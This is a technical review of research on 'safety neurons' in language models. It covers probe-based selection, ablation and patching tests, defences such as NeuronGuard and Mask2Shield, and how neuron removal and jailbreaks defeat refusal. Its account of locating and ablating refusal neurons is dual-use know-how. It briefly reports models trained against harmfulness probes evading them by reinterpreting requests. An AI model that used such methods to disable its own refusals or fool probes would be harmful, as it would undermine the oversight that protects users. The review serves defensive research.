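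In a real model, the contributions would be unequal and would probably vary by request. In Qwen3 8B, the rows LRP chose for hate and for crime had a Jaccard overlap of 44.5%, and the rows it chose for medical and for legal requests had an overlap of 28.7%. The overlap between a topic from the first pair and one from the second was at most 13%. A list of "safety neurons" may therefore depend a good deal on which harms the prompts cover. This is another reason for caution about NeST's dataset test, since two datasets with similar topics would tend to give similar lists.

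### Single neurons or a direction

Redundancy also raises the more basic question of whether single neurons are the right units for describing refusal. Much of the work on refusal describes it as a direction in the residual stream, to which many neurons can contribute. Eswar and colleagues note that researchers disagree about this too, and have described refusal as one direction, as several independent directions, and as something a single neuron can control. Several independent directions would fit Eswar and colleagues' own result well, because different sets of rows could act on different directions.

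For years, most interpretability researchers thought single neurons were poor units of analysis because many respond to unrelated things. The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in each neuron. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the main evidence for this. Cammarata splits each neuron into two halves, its positive and negative activations, and estimates that in Qwen3 32B roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation is included.

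A month later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reached a compatible conclusion by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the token "John" more likely.

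Probes use only a neuron's activation and ignore its effect on the model's output. A neuron might push the model toward saying "I can't" both when a request is harmful and when a harmless request needs information the model doesn't have. It would be a real safety neuron with a single clear function. But if the probe's harmless prompts included many requests for information the model lacked, the neuron's activation would predict harm poorly, and the probe might give it a small weight.

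A neuron with a clear meaning can still be one of many involved in a behaviour. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of them represent concepts related to the fact. Refusal could also depend on many neurons that are each easy to understand, with no single neuron determining whether the model refuses.

Models use a large number of neurons on each token. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a small share matter at any moment. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active per token to limit the increase in prediction loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons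 needed rose about twentyfold.

The neuron and direction views are compatible, because neurons produce much of what appears along a direction. If $r$ is a refusal direction of length 1, feed-forward neurons contribute

$$\sum_{\ell,i} a_{\ell,i}\,(w_{\ell,i}\cdot r)$$

to the residual stream along it, where $a_{\ell,i}$ is the activation of product channel $i$ in layer $\ell$ and $w_{\ell,i}$ is its row of $W_{\text{down}}$. Attention adds further terms, and rescaling complicates the sum.

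Ten neurons that each contribute 1 produce the same total as a thousand that each contribute 0.01, so someone who measured only the direction couldn't tell the two cases apart. A selector's list of ten neurons could be complete in the first case, but any ten would account for only 1% of the signal in the second, however clear their individual meanings.

Evidence that a neuron can change behaviour doesn't show which case applies. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), the vectors that chosen neurons add to the residual stream steered models about as well as trained methods did. But a researcher can make such a vector as large as steering requires, while the same neuron might contribute very little when the model refuses an ordinary harmful request.

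## Refitting the probes while the model trains

A list of selected neurons describes the model as it was when the researcher fitted the probes. If training continues, the list can go out of date, because each update changes the weights that determine when neurons fire. NeuronGuard and Mask2Shield deliberately train other neurons to take over refusal. If they succeed, the original list no longer includes all the neurons that matter for refusal.

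Probes lose accuracy as a model changes. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The score of a probe fitted before this training fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half the loss. However, this experiment measured how well a probe reads information, and a probe can become less accurate even if the same neurons still matter most.

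### One cycle of NeuronGuard

Gao and colleagues apply NeuronGuard while fine-tuning a model on an ordinary task, such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative. They use LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. At the first step, they fit the probes on the 750 harmful and 750 harmless prompts and list the top 5% of neurons in each layer.

The list then stays the same for 200 training steps. At each step, the model processes some harmful prompts twice, once normally and once with all the listed neurons set to zero. Training lowers the sum of three losses:

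$$L_{\text{safe}} = \mathrm{CE}(y_{\text{ref}}, p) + \mathrm{CE}(y_{\text{ref}}, p_{\text{abl}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{abl}} \,\|\, p).$$

Here $p$ is the model's normal probability distribution over the next token, $p_{\text{abl}}$ is the distribution with the listed neurons ablated, and $y_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed refusal. CE is cross-entropy, the same kind of penalty that logistic regression uses. The first term trains the model to refuse when no neurons are ablated, and the second trains it to refuse when the listed neurons are. The third is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different.

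Suppose the model gives the first word of the refusal a probability of 0.9 normally and 0.3 under ablation. The loss on that word is then $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$ in the normal pass and $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.20$ in the ablated pass. If we group all other words together, the KL divergence between the two passes is about 1.03. Most of the training pressure therefore comes from the ablated pass.

An ablated neuron outputs zero whatever its weights are, so the model can lower the second loss only by changing what the other neurons do. The first loss has no such restriction and can strengthen the listed neurons further. The third loss can fall either because the ablated output moves towards the normal one or because the normal output comes to depend less on the listed neurons.

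The model also has to learn its ordinary task, which can conflict with the safety goal. Gao and colleagues compute a separate gradient for each goal and check whether the two point in opposing directions. If they do, the method picks one at random and removes the part that opposes the other. For example, suppose the task gradient is $(2, 0)$ and the safety gradient is $(-1, 1)$. Correcting the safety gradient changes it to $(0, 1)$, and the update is based on the sum, $(2, 1)$. Correcting the task gradient instead changes it to $(1, 1)$, and the sum is $(0, 2)$.

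After 200 steps, Gao and colleagues refit the probes and replace the list. They expect the new list to include neurons that have started to carry the safety signal, so that ablating them spreads the signal further.

Two features of the cycle could limit this. The list always contains 5% of each layer, so if the neurons that contribute to refusal grew from 5% to 20% of a layer, the list could include at most a quarter of them. Each new list also replaces the old one, so neurons from earlier lists become active again, and the model could go back to relying on them.

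Li and colleagues also refit probes, but without training the model in between. They want to find backup neurons, which become active only when the main ones are silent. After confirming a first set of neurons with a causal test, they ablate those neurons by holding them at their average activation on safe prompts. They then record all activations again and fit new probes to the altered model's refusals. They do this for up to three rounds, keeping every confirmed neuron ablated. NeuronGuard fits its probes to the intact model, so it could miss backup neurons.

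### How often to refit

Gao and colleagues tried five refresh intervals on Llama 3.1 8B with the film-review task. They measured attack success on harmful requests both after removing selected neurons from the trained model and under five kinds of jailbreak. Without a defence, attack success after neuron removal was 0.89.

| Refresh interval $N$ | Fits, if batch size is 16 | Neuron removal | Five jailbreaks | Training time (seconds) | Task accuracy |
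|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.01 | 2,628 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 13 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.01 | 1,427 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 7 | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.01 | 829 | 0.93 |
| 400 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.05 | 673 | 0.93 |
| 800 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.12 to 0.17 | 619 | 0.93 |

The default of 200 is a reasonable compromise. Lowering it to 100 reduces attack success under neuron removal by only 0.03, but makes training take 72% longer and reduces accuracy by three points.

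The interval $N$ is measured in training steps, so the number of refits depends on the batch size, which Gao and colleagues don't report. They train on 2,000 examples for 10 epochs, which takes 1,250 steps if we assume a batch size of 16. The algorithm fits probes at step 1 and every $N$ steps after that, so $N = 200$ gives fits at steps 1, 201, 401 and so on up to 1,201, for one initial fit and six refits. A batch size of 8 would give 13 fits in total. A batch size of 32 would give four, and with $N = 800$ the algorithm would never refit the probes.

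The training times aren't enough to work out the batch size either. If every fit took equally long, raising $N$ from 200 to 400 should save about half as much time as raising it from 100 to 200. It saved about a quarter as much (156 seconds, compared with 597).

With a batch size of 16, the last fit would be at step 1,201 for all four shorter intervals. Their final lists would then be equally recent, so the difference between 0.01 and 0.10 would have to come from earlier in training.

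Gao and colleagues describe a short interval as more accurate but slower, which doesn't explain why the model then gets worse at classifying film reviews. Frequent refitting seems to do something besides keeping the list of neurons up to date. It may, for example, ablate a greater variety of neurons over the course of training.

### Ablating more neurons

The size of the list has a similar effect. In another sweep on the same model and task, Gao and colleagues varied the fraction of neurons they ablated in each layer and kept the interval at 200.

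| Fraction ablated | Neuron removal | Five jailbreaks | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.09 | 0.93 |
| 5% | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.92 |
| 15% | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| 25% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.84 |

The default setting has an accuracy of 0.92 here and 0.93 in the interval sweep, so differences of 0.01 probably mean little.

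A longer list is likely to contain more real safety neurons, and the model then has to learn to refuse without them. But it also contains more of the other neurons. Dropout, a standard training technique, switches off random neurons so that a network doesn't depend on any particular one. Ablating a quarter of each layer could have some of the same effect, even if the probe identified the wrong neurons.

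Refitting could increase the total number of neurons ablated across all fits, even if the model never changed. In Behrouzi and colleagues' seed test, two lists shared about 87% of their neurons on average. Suppose NeuronGuard's refits varied that much by chance, and every replacement were a neuron that had not been listed before. Each refit would then add 0.65% of the layer's neurons to the total. NeuronGuard would have ablated about 9% of the layer at some point after seven fits, and about 21% after 25.

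These figures are upper limits, since neurons near the cutoff would probably leave the list and return. Ablating neurons at different times also differs from ablating them together. Still, the longer lists in the second sweep and the shorter intervals in the first both make attacks less successful and reduce task accuracy. A run that ablated more neurons without tracking changes in the model might therefore produce much of the benefit that Gao and colleagues attribute to keeping the list current.

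### Testing whether refreshing helps

To test the effect of refreshing the list, Gao and colleagues used a fixed one instead. Attack success when neurons were removed rose from 0.04 to 0.29. They take this as a sign that a list made only once becomes outdated.

The fixed list came from SafeNeuron's selector, which doesn't use probe weights. The comparison therefore changed both the method of choosing neurons and the refitting schedule, and either could explain the result. The missing run would fit NeuronGuard's own probes once and keep that list until the end of training.

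The table puts the fixed list next to other versions of NeuronGuard, all on Llama 3.1 8B and film reviews.

| Version | Neuron removal | Five jailbreaks | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.89 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Refusal training only, no ablation | 0.71 | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.92 |
| Ablation without the KL term | 0.78 | 0.09 to 0.13 | 0.89 |
| No correction of conflicting gradients | 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.59 |
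| Both gradients corrected at once | 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.17 | 0.66 |
| SafeNeuron's selector, fixed list | 0.29 | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Probes refitted every 800 steps | 0.26 | 0.12 to 0.17 | 0.93 |
| Full NeuronGuard | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.92 |

Staleness does not seem to be the whole explanation. If it were, a list that never changes should do at least as badly as one that changes every 800 steps. The two are about equal under neuron removal, but the fixed list does much better against jailbreaks, which succeed at rates of 0.03 to 0.05 instead of 0.12 to 0.17. The choice of selector may therefore matter too. With the 800-step interval, NeuronGuard does worse against jailbreaks than refusal training with no ablation, which is hard to explain if an old list is merely less useful.

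Refitting the probes is not enough by itself. Without the KL term, ablation with regular refits leaves attack success at 0.78, slightly worse than training without ablation. Without the gradient correction, attack success is 0.80, even with all three safety losses and the refits still in place. Accuracy in that run is only 0.59 on a two-label task, so the training may have failed more generally. The components seem to depend on one another, so it is risky to credit the final result to any one of them.

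All the figures are averages over ten random seeds, but Gao and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between seeds. More importantly, none of their runs ablated random neurons on the same schedule. They also didn't measure how much the list of neurons changed between refits, so it is unclear whether refusal moved to new neurons or the lists differed by chance.

Three further runs would help to separate the explanations:

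- The first would fit the probes once and keep the list, which isolates the schedule.
- The second would refit every 200 steps with a new seed, but always to activations from the original model. Its lists would change only by chance.
- The third would draw a new random 5% of each layer every 200 steps.

If the second run did as well as full NeuronGuard, the benefit would not come from tracking the model's changes. If the third run did as well, the probe would be unnecessary.

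### Methods that select neurons once

Other defences never refresh their lists, but they use them in different ways.

| Method | When it selects neurons | What it does with them |
|---|---|---|
| NeST | Once, before training | Trains only these neurons |
| Mask2Shield | Once, before training | Ablates them while training on harmful prompts |
| SafeNeuron | Once, before training | Freezes them and trains the rest |
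| NeuronGuard | Every 200 steps | Ablates them while training on harmful prompts |

An outdated list of neurons should matter least for NeST, which trains only the selected neurons and freezes all other weights. The rest of the network behaves differently only because its inputs from those neurons change. Behrouzi and colleagues also reused a base model's list on ten versions that other developers had fine-tuned for new tasks or languages. Retraining the listed neurons cut average attack success from 53.8% to 0.8%. An old list can therefore still be useful, but the experiment didn't compare it with a new list or a random one, so it doesn't show that the old list still contains the right neurons.

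Mask2Shield is closer to NeuronGuard. Ying and colleagues choose the neurons once, then train on 600 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts for four epochs. Each update uses one pair, so they keep the same list for 2,400 updates, three times NeuronGuard's longest interval. The trained models still resisted neuron removal well, even though the test selected neurons again after training. A fixed list can apparently be enough to spread refusal, at least with that method.

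The number of updates isn't a fair way to compare how stale a probe is across methods. Ying and colleagues train all the weights with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, while Gao and colleagues train a LoRA correction with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. A rule that refits the probe based on how far the activations have moved would transfer more easily between methods than one that refits it after a fixed number of steps.

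Ying and colleagues ran the random control that NeuronGuard lacks. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, 209 of 313 attacks succeeded after training with a random list of neurons of the same length, compared with 2 for the selected neurons and 220 with no ablation. This is good evidence that ablating arbitrary neurons isn't enough for Mask2Shield to work. The result may not apply to NeuronGuard, because the random list was fixed and contained only about 0.5% of the channels. NeuronGuard ablates ten times that share and keeps changing which neurons it ablates.

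### What NeuronGuard's theorem covers

Gao and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that ablation reduces attack success. They assume that a layer has $s$ true safety neurons and that an attacker can exploit each one independently with probability $\alpha$. If exploiting a single neuron is enough, the attacker's chance of success is

$$P_{\text{before}} = 1-(1-\alpha)^s.$$

Let $c$ be the coverage, the share of true safety neurons that the probe selects. The argument treats the selected neurons as unavailable to the attacker, so only $(1-c)s$ remain:

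$$P_{\text{after}} = 1-(1-\alpha)^{(1-c)s}.$$

With 100 safety neurons, $\alpha = 0.01$ and a coverage of one half, the chance falls from 0.63 to 0.39. The theorem also requires the average KL divergence between the ablated and normal outputs on harmful prompts to be at most $(P_{\text{before}} - P_{\text{after}})^2/2$, about 0.029 here. Under these conditions, an upper bound on attack success is no higher with the defence than without it, but this doesn't guarantee that fewer attacks succeed.

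The main problem is that Gao and colleagues' formula for $P_{\text{after}}$ assumes permanent ablation, but NeuronGuard ablates neurons only during training. Once the model is released, those neurons are active again and an attacker can change them, so the number of available targets hasn't fallen to $(1-c)s$.

The formula also implies that adding safety neurons makes an attack more likely to succeed, because in the theorem exploiting any one of them is enough. This conflicts with the reason for spreading refusal over more neurons, which is meant to force an attacker to disable many of them to stop the refusal. With 700 safety neurons instead of 100 and everything else unchanged, the two probabilities are 0.999 and 0.970. The ablated and normal outputs would then have to be about 70 times closer, with a KL divergence of at most 0.0004.

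Coverage is also an assumption, and the one a sceptic is most likely to doubt. The "true" safety neurons are again defined as those with a large enough difference in average activation, whether or not they affect refusal. Gao and colleagues note that one can estimate coverage from held-out data. But anyone who can compute the averages could skip the probe and ablate the neurons that meet the definition.

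The refresh interval doesn't appear in the theorem. Refitting might help keep the coverage high as the model changes, but the proof applies to only one list at a time. It gives no reason to prefer a list that changes over an equally good one that stays fixed.

### Frozen, updated and retrained probes

Some recent studies more directly compare schedules for refitting probes, but their purpose is to use the probe's score as a training signal. The model generates text, the probe scores its activations, and training changes the model to lower that score. These studies fit their probes to the residual stream and don't use the probe weights to identify neurons.

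*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used this method on two models that mostly complied with harmful requests. One was a version of Llama 3 8B that had lost its refusals, and the other was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, whose developers hadn't trained it to refuse. The probes learned from 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies from BeaverTails, the collection that Gao and colleagues use for prompts. The experiments compared three schedules:

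- A frozen probe keeps its original weights throughout.
- An updated probe continues learning from its current weights after every change to the model.
- A retrained probe starts again from scratch after every change.

The table gives the average harmfulness of replies to direct requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each trained model, it uses the checkpoint that was least harmful on a separate set of prompts, chosen from the checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original model's general ability.

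| Model and probe | Before training | Frozen | Updated | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, one linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mistral, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama, one linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Refitting the probe made a large difference in every row. Whether the probe continued from its old weights or started again mattered less. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* reports the same pattern, but its experiment is so similar that it adds little independent support.

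In the selected checkpoints with updated probes, the models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful prompts. Some replies reinterpreted the request, such as by answering a question about making a bomb with a recipe for a "bomb dish", and others were garbled. Training against a signal for harmful content therefore reduced harmful replies but produced few of the refusals that safety neurons are supposed to explain.

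The reason the frozen probes failed also limits what we can learn from them about neuron lists. Training moved the activations for harmful and harmless text in the same direction until the frozen probes classified both as harmless. A new linear probe could still distinguish the two groups.

Suppose a neuron averages 3 on harmful text and 1 on harmless text, and the probe's cutoff is 2. If training lowers both averages by 2.5, they become 0.5 and −1.5. The old cutoff now labels both groups harmless, but the difference between them is still 2, so a ranking by mean difference would put the neuron in the same place as before. A frozen probe can stop working while the list of neurons it produced is still up to date.

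The updated and retrained linear probes turned by as much as about 90 degrees from the original, at which point the new weights had almost no overall similarity to the old ones. If the same happened to probes on feed-forward neurons, the neurons with the largest weights would probably change too, and so would a list based on those weights. However, this training pushed the activations directly against the probe. NeuronGuard uses its probes only to choose what to ablate, so there may be much less pressure on them. Some of the turning could also come from the fitting itself, since quite different weights can separate the same two groups.

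Frozen probes don't always fail. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) found that ordinary probes could remain usable when the training signal came from preference training. Probes retrained afterwards consistently detected toxicity well again.

Refitting can also introduce errors. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied probes that detect whether a model is representing a statement as true. The researchers gave one model 15 different instructions without changing its weights. They compared a frozen probe, fitted once under the default instruction, with probes refitted under each of the others. For one instruction, both the frozen and refitted probes scored a perfect 1.000 on trials in which the model dealt with an ally. On trials with a rival, the frozen probe scored 0.986, but the refitted one scored 0.080, so its answers were almost entirely backwards.

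Refitted probes also gave very different scores for pairs of instructions under which the model deceived about equally often. The median difference within a pair was 0.335, compared with 0.025 for the frozen probe. But on a Gemma 9B model trained with rewards, refitted probes did better on a new task, reaching 1.000 while frozen ones scored as low as 0.282.

When a refitted probe gives a different answer, either the model or the probe's solution may have changed. The same is true when NeuronGuard's lists change. Saving the model at each refresh and fitting two probes with different seeds to each saved copy could make the cause clearer. If lists from different copies overlapped much less than two lists from the same copy, the model's activations would have changed enough to alter the selection. If the overlaps were about equal, most of the changes in the lists would be due to chance.

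## Testing whether the selected neurons cause refusal

A list of neurons can be stable and up to date and still have nothing to do with refusal. To find out whether the neurons matter, a researcher has to change their activations and see whether the model still refuses. The basic experiment has three steps:

1. Run the model on harmful prompts and record how often it refuses.
2. Run it again with the selected neurons ablated.
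3. Run it a third time with the same number of random neurons ablated in the same layers.

If refusals fall much further in step 2 than in step 3, the selected neurons contribute to refusal. The random neurons are needed for comparison because ablating any neurons disturbs the model, which may reduce refusals just by making its writing less coherent. They have to come from the same layers as the selected neurons because some layers matter more than others. If every selected neuron were in layer 15 and the random ones came from all 32 layers, the experiment might only show that layer 15 is important. Eswar and colleagues matched their random rows layer by layer for this reason.

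Ablation tests whether refusal depends on the neurons. Activation patching can test whether the neurons are enough to produce it, for example by copying their activations from a harmful prompt into a run on a harmless one and seeing whether the model refuses. The two tests can give different answers when two groups of neurons can each trigger a refusal, because the model can still refuse when only one group is ablated.

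### What to put in place of the activation

Zero is the simplest replacement value, but it can be outside a neuron's normal range. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 5 on harmful prompts and 3 on harmless ones. Setting it to zero on harmful prompts changes it by 5 on average, although the two kinds of prompt differ by only 2. If the neuron never outputs zero in normal use, later layers receive an input unlike those they were trained on, and the model's reply may change for that reason alone.

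Mean ablation instead replaces the neuron's activation with a typical value. Li and colleagues use the neuron's average on safe prompts, which would be 3 here. This shows what the model would do if the neuron had responded as it does to a safe request. To check how much their replacements disturbed the model, they measured the average length of the residual vectors, which changed by less than 0.5% when they patched one neuron.

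Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. Take two matched prompts of opposite kinds, and let $a$ be the neuron's activation on the prompt being tested and $a'$ its activation on the other. Replacing $a$ with a value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2v - (a + a')}{a - a'}.$$

The dose is 1 if the activation doesn't change, 0 if $v$ is halfway between the two activations, and −1 if $v$ equals the neuron's activation on the opposite prompt. If a neuron's activation is 5 on the harmful prompt and 3 on the safe one, mean ablation using the safe-prompt mean gives a dose of −1, and zero ablation gives −4. For a neuron with activations of 1 and −1, zero ablation gives a dose of 0. A researcher who set both neurons to zero would move the first much further relative to the gap between its two activations, and might wrongly conclude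 that it matters more.

"Mean ablation" is also ambiguous. Replacing a neuron's activation with its average over safe prompts reverses the neuron's signal, while using the average over an equal mix of harmful and safe prompts only removes the signal.

Setting a gate channel to zero shuts off the neuron's entire output, whereas holding it at its safe average lets the neuron contribute roughly what it normally does to a safe reply.

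### Why one neuron at a time is not enough

The ablation test that needs the least compute is to change one neuron and measure how much the probability of a refusal drops. But when a model is nearly certain to refuse, this drop can be tiny even for a neuron that helps cause the refusal.

Suppose the log-odds of refusal are 6, a probability of 0.9975, and six neurons each contribute 1. Ablating one of them lowers the log-odds to 5 and the probability to 0.9933, a drop of 0.004. Ablating all six lowers the probability to 0.5. The six separate drops add up to 0.025, about a twentieth of the joint drop. Comparing the neurons with random ones partly corrects for this, because the random neurons' effects are also smaller when the probability is near 1.

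Redundant neurons also interact, since ablating one may change nothing while the others still work.

In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) checked how common such interactions are. For 105 pairs of neurons in four models, they compared the effect of ablating both neurons with the sum of their separate effects. To avoid the ceiling, they measured the gap between the model's scores for refusal words and compliance words before the model converts these scores to probabilities. In Qwen3 4B, among neurons with measurable effects, the mismatch averaged 2.2% of the joint effect. This suggests that interactions between strong neurons are small, but the check provides little evidence about neurons whose individual effects are too small to measure, which are the ones a single-neuron test would miss.

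Self-repair also complicates ablation tests, because if other neurons compensate for an ablated one, the model still refuses and the ablated neuron looks unimportant. Ahmad and colleagues argue that an apparent backup is often a neuron that was already counteracting the main component before the ablation, rather than one that switches on when the main component fails, as is usually assumed.

They studied four models judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons (the "core") carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They then varied the core's dose and measured how much other units further along in the network contributed to the correct verdict. Each contribution $E$ followed a nearly straight line:

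$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

A neuron with $\text{own} = 1$ and $\gamma = -3$ contributes −2 in the normal model, where $\lambda = 1$, so it opposes the verdict. If an ablation brings the core's dose to 0, the same neuron contributes +1. It appears to compensate for the ablation, but its response to the core, $\gamma$, has not changed. Ahmad and colleagues call such units counterweights. Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 52 were counterweights and 16 had a clearly positive $\gamma$. These proportions may not apply more widely, because contributions were linear in the dose only between −1 and 1, and the researchers had picked units that visibly promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

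If refusal works similarly, ablation understates the importance of the main neurons. Removing a neuron that contributes 10 to a refusal signal might lower the signal by only 6, because the counterweights that were subtracting 4 stop doing so. Ablating a counterweight in the normal model would make refusal more likely, but ablating it after removing the main neurons could make refusal less likely. Ahmad and colleagues did not test refusal, so this remains a conjecture.

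### From a million neurons to about ninety

In their August 2026 study of ten vision-language models, Li and colleagues take many of these problems into account. They first screen about a million neurons per model, which leaves between 1,800 and 2,300 candidates. They then rank the candidates by the absolute value of their z-scores and test the top 500 individually.

For each neuron, they run the model on 250 harmful prompts while holding that neuron at its average activation on safe prompts. They measure the total probability the model gives to the first tokens of 17 standard refusal phrases, such as "I cannot". The neuron's effect is the average drop in this probability.

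They do the same for 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool, spread across the layers in the same proportions as the candidates. Each candidate then gets a score

$$Z_n = \frac{\text{average drop for neuron } n - \mu_{\text{ctrl}}}{\sigma_{\text{ctrl}}},$$

where $\mu_{\text{ctrl}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{ctrl}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the controls' drops. If the controls average 0.0002 with a standard deviation of 0.001, a candidate with a drop of 0.004 scores 3.8.

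With 500 tests, some neurons would score highly by chance, so Li and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at the same 5% level as *Tripwire*. If 50 of 500 neurons pass, for example, the weakest must have a p-value of at most $0.05 \times 50/500 = 0.005$, or a $Z_n$ of at least about 2.6.

The 5% false discovery rate assumes that the controls' drops follow a normal distribution. Only one or two of 300 controls should pass a p-value cutoff of 0.005, which is too few to check whether the distribution is still normal that far out. If ordinary neurons occasionally have large effects, the true rate could be higher.

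The first round confirmed between 34 and 76 neurons per model. That is roughly 1.5% to 4% of the candidates, and it is tempting to conclude that the screening was wrong at least 96% of the time. There are several reasons not to:

- Most candidates never had a causal test. With a budget of 500, between 1,300 and 1,800 candidates per model went untested. Of those tested, about 7% to 15% passed.
- An unconfirmed neuron may act jointly with others, or have an effect that the ceiling or self-repair hides.
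- The test looks only at the first word of the reply, so it misses neurons that affect refusal later on.
- A neuron also had to have a probe sign that agreed with the patching result. This apparently excludes neurons that help the model refuse by becoming less active.

The 7% to 15% pass rate may overstate the rate for all candidates, because the researchers tested those with the most extreme scores first. Still, only two or three of 500 ordinary neurons should pass a cutoff of 0.005, so the screening found important neurons far more often than chance would. But the ranking barely uses the probe weights, so the result doesn't show how much the probe contributed, or how many neurons would pass on a list ranked by weight, such as NeST's.

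Li and colleagues repeated the search with the confirmed neurons ablated, and after three rounds they had found a total of 48 to 130 neurons per model, with an average of 88. They had found only 38% to 78% of each model's total in the first round, and they interpret the later neurons as backups that self-repair had hidden.

Some of the extra neurons found in later rounds may not be backups. Removing confirmed neurons from the pool frees places among the 500 candidates, and refitting the probes changes the ranking, so later rounds test neurons that the first round never reached. Running a second round with the first neurons left active would show how many of the extra neurons are backups.

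### What happened when the confirmed neurons were silent

Li and colleagues then ablated all of a model's confirmed neurons together. The table shows the drop in refusals in percentage points, first on held-out prompts from the same sources and then on 200 prompts from Do-Not-Answer, a separate collection. For these two columns, GPT-4o judged which replies were refusals. The last column shows the drop on Do-Not-Answer when the researchers searched the replies for refusal phrases instead.

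| Model | Neurons, round 1 | Neurons, all rounds | Same sources, judged | New source, judged | New source, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76 | 105 | 21.0 | 16.5 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 34 | 48 | 33.0 | 21.0 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 55 | 92 | 15.5 | 7.5 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 50 | 73 | 14.5 | 4.5 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 67 | 100 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B Thinking | 50 | 130 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 35.0 |
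| InternVL3.5 8B | 60 | 82 | 21.0 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 43 | 77 | 18.5 | 11.5 | 22.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64 | 123 | 17.5 | 2.0 | 23.5 |
| GLM-4.1V 9B Thinking | 40 | 51 | 29.5 | 8.0 | 17.0 |

Ablating the selected neurons reduced refusals by 9 to 33 points on prompts from the same sources and by 2 to 21 points on prompts from the new source. Accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested on a standard exam benchmark, so the ablation did not simply break the models.

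The size of the effect depends heavily on the prompts. Li and colleagues also used 472 harmful requests that at least eight of the ten models refused when given as plain text. Averaged over eight image conditions, including one with no image, refusals of these requests fell by 8 to 87 points depending on the model, with a mean of 43. GLM-4.1V's refusals fell by 65 points on these requests but by only 8 on Do-Not-Answer.

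These are large effects for so few neurons, and 88 random neurons seem unlikely to match them. But the study has random controls only for the single-neuron tests. For the joint ablation, the main comparison is with neurons that the same procedure had linked to harmful images, and no model had more than nine of those. The same number of random neurons from the same layers would have been a better comparison.

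In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the procedure confirmed only one image neuron. Ablating it cut refusals by 40 points on held-out images from the same collection, but did not reduce them on images from outside that collection. A neuron can pass a causal test even if its effect depends on some peculiarity of the test data, so results on new prompts matter as much for ablation as for probes.

The last column of the table also raises the possibility that some of the confirmed neurons control how a model refuses more than whether it does. In Gemma 4 31B, the ablation removed refusal phrases from 23.5% of the replies, but GPT-4o counted only 2% fewer refusals, or four prompts out of 200. Most of the affected replies were apparently still refusals, worded differently. On the 472 requests, the two measures almost agreed for Gemma, but in Qwen3.5 9B the judged drop in refusals was only 9% of the drop in refusal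 phrases.

The confirmation test doesn't distinguish between these roles. If patching a neuron changes the opening of a reply from "I'm sorry" to "Making this is illegal", the probability of a standard refusal opening falls, and the neuron may pass the test.

In an extreme case described by Liu and colleagues, ablating 50 feed-forward neurons changed the format of the replies to 80% of 520 harmful prompts, but only three replies contained harmful content, all with disclaimers. They conclude that the neurons control the refusal template and not the decision to refuse. Measuring refusal only by searching for refusal phrases could have made these look like very important safety neurons.

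### Earlier comparisons with other selectors

In 2024, causal tests had already given a reason to doubt probes. When Wei and colleagues probed the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 2 7B Chat, more than half of the probes could tell harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy. Because so many probes were this accurate, accuracy was little help in identifying which heads the model relied on.

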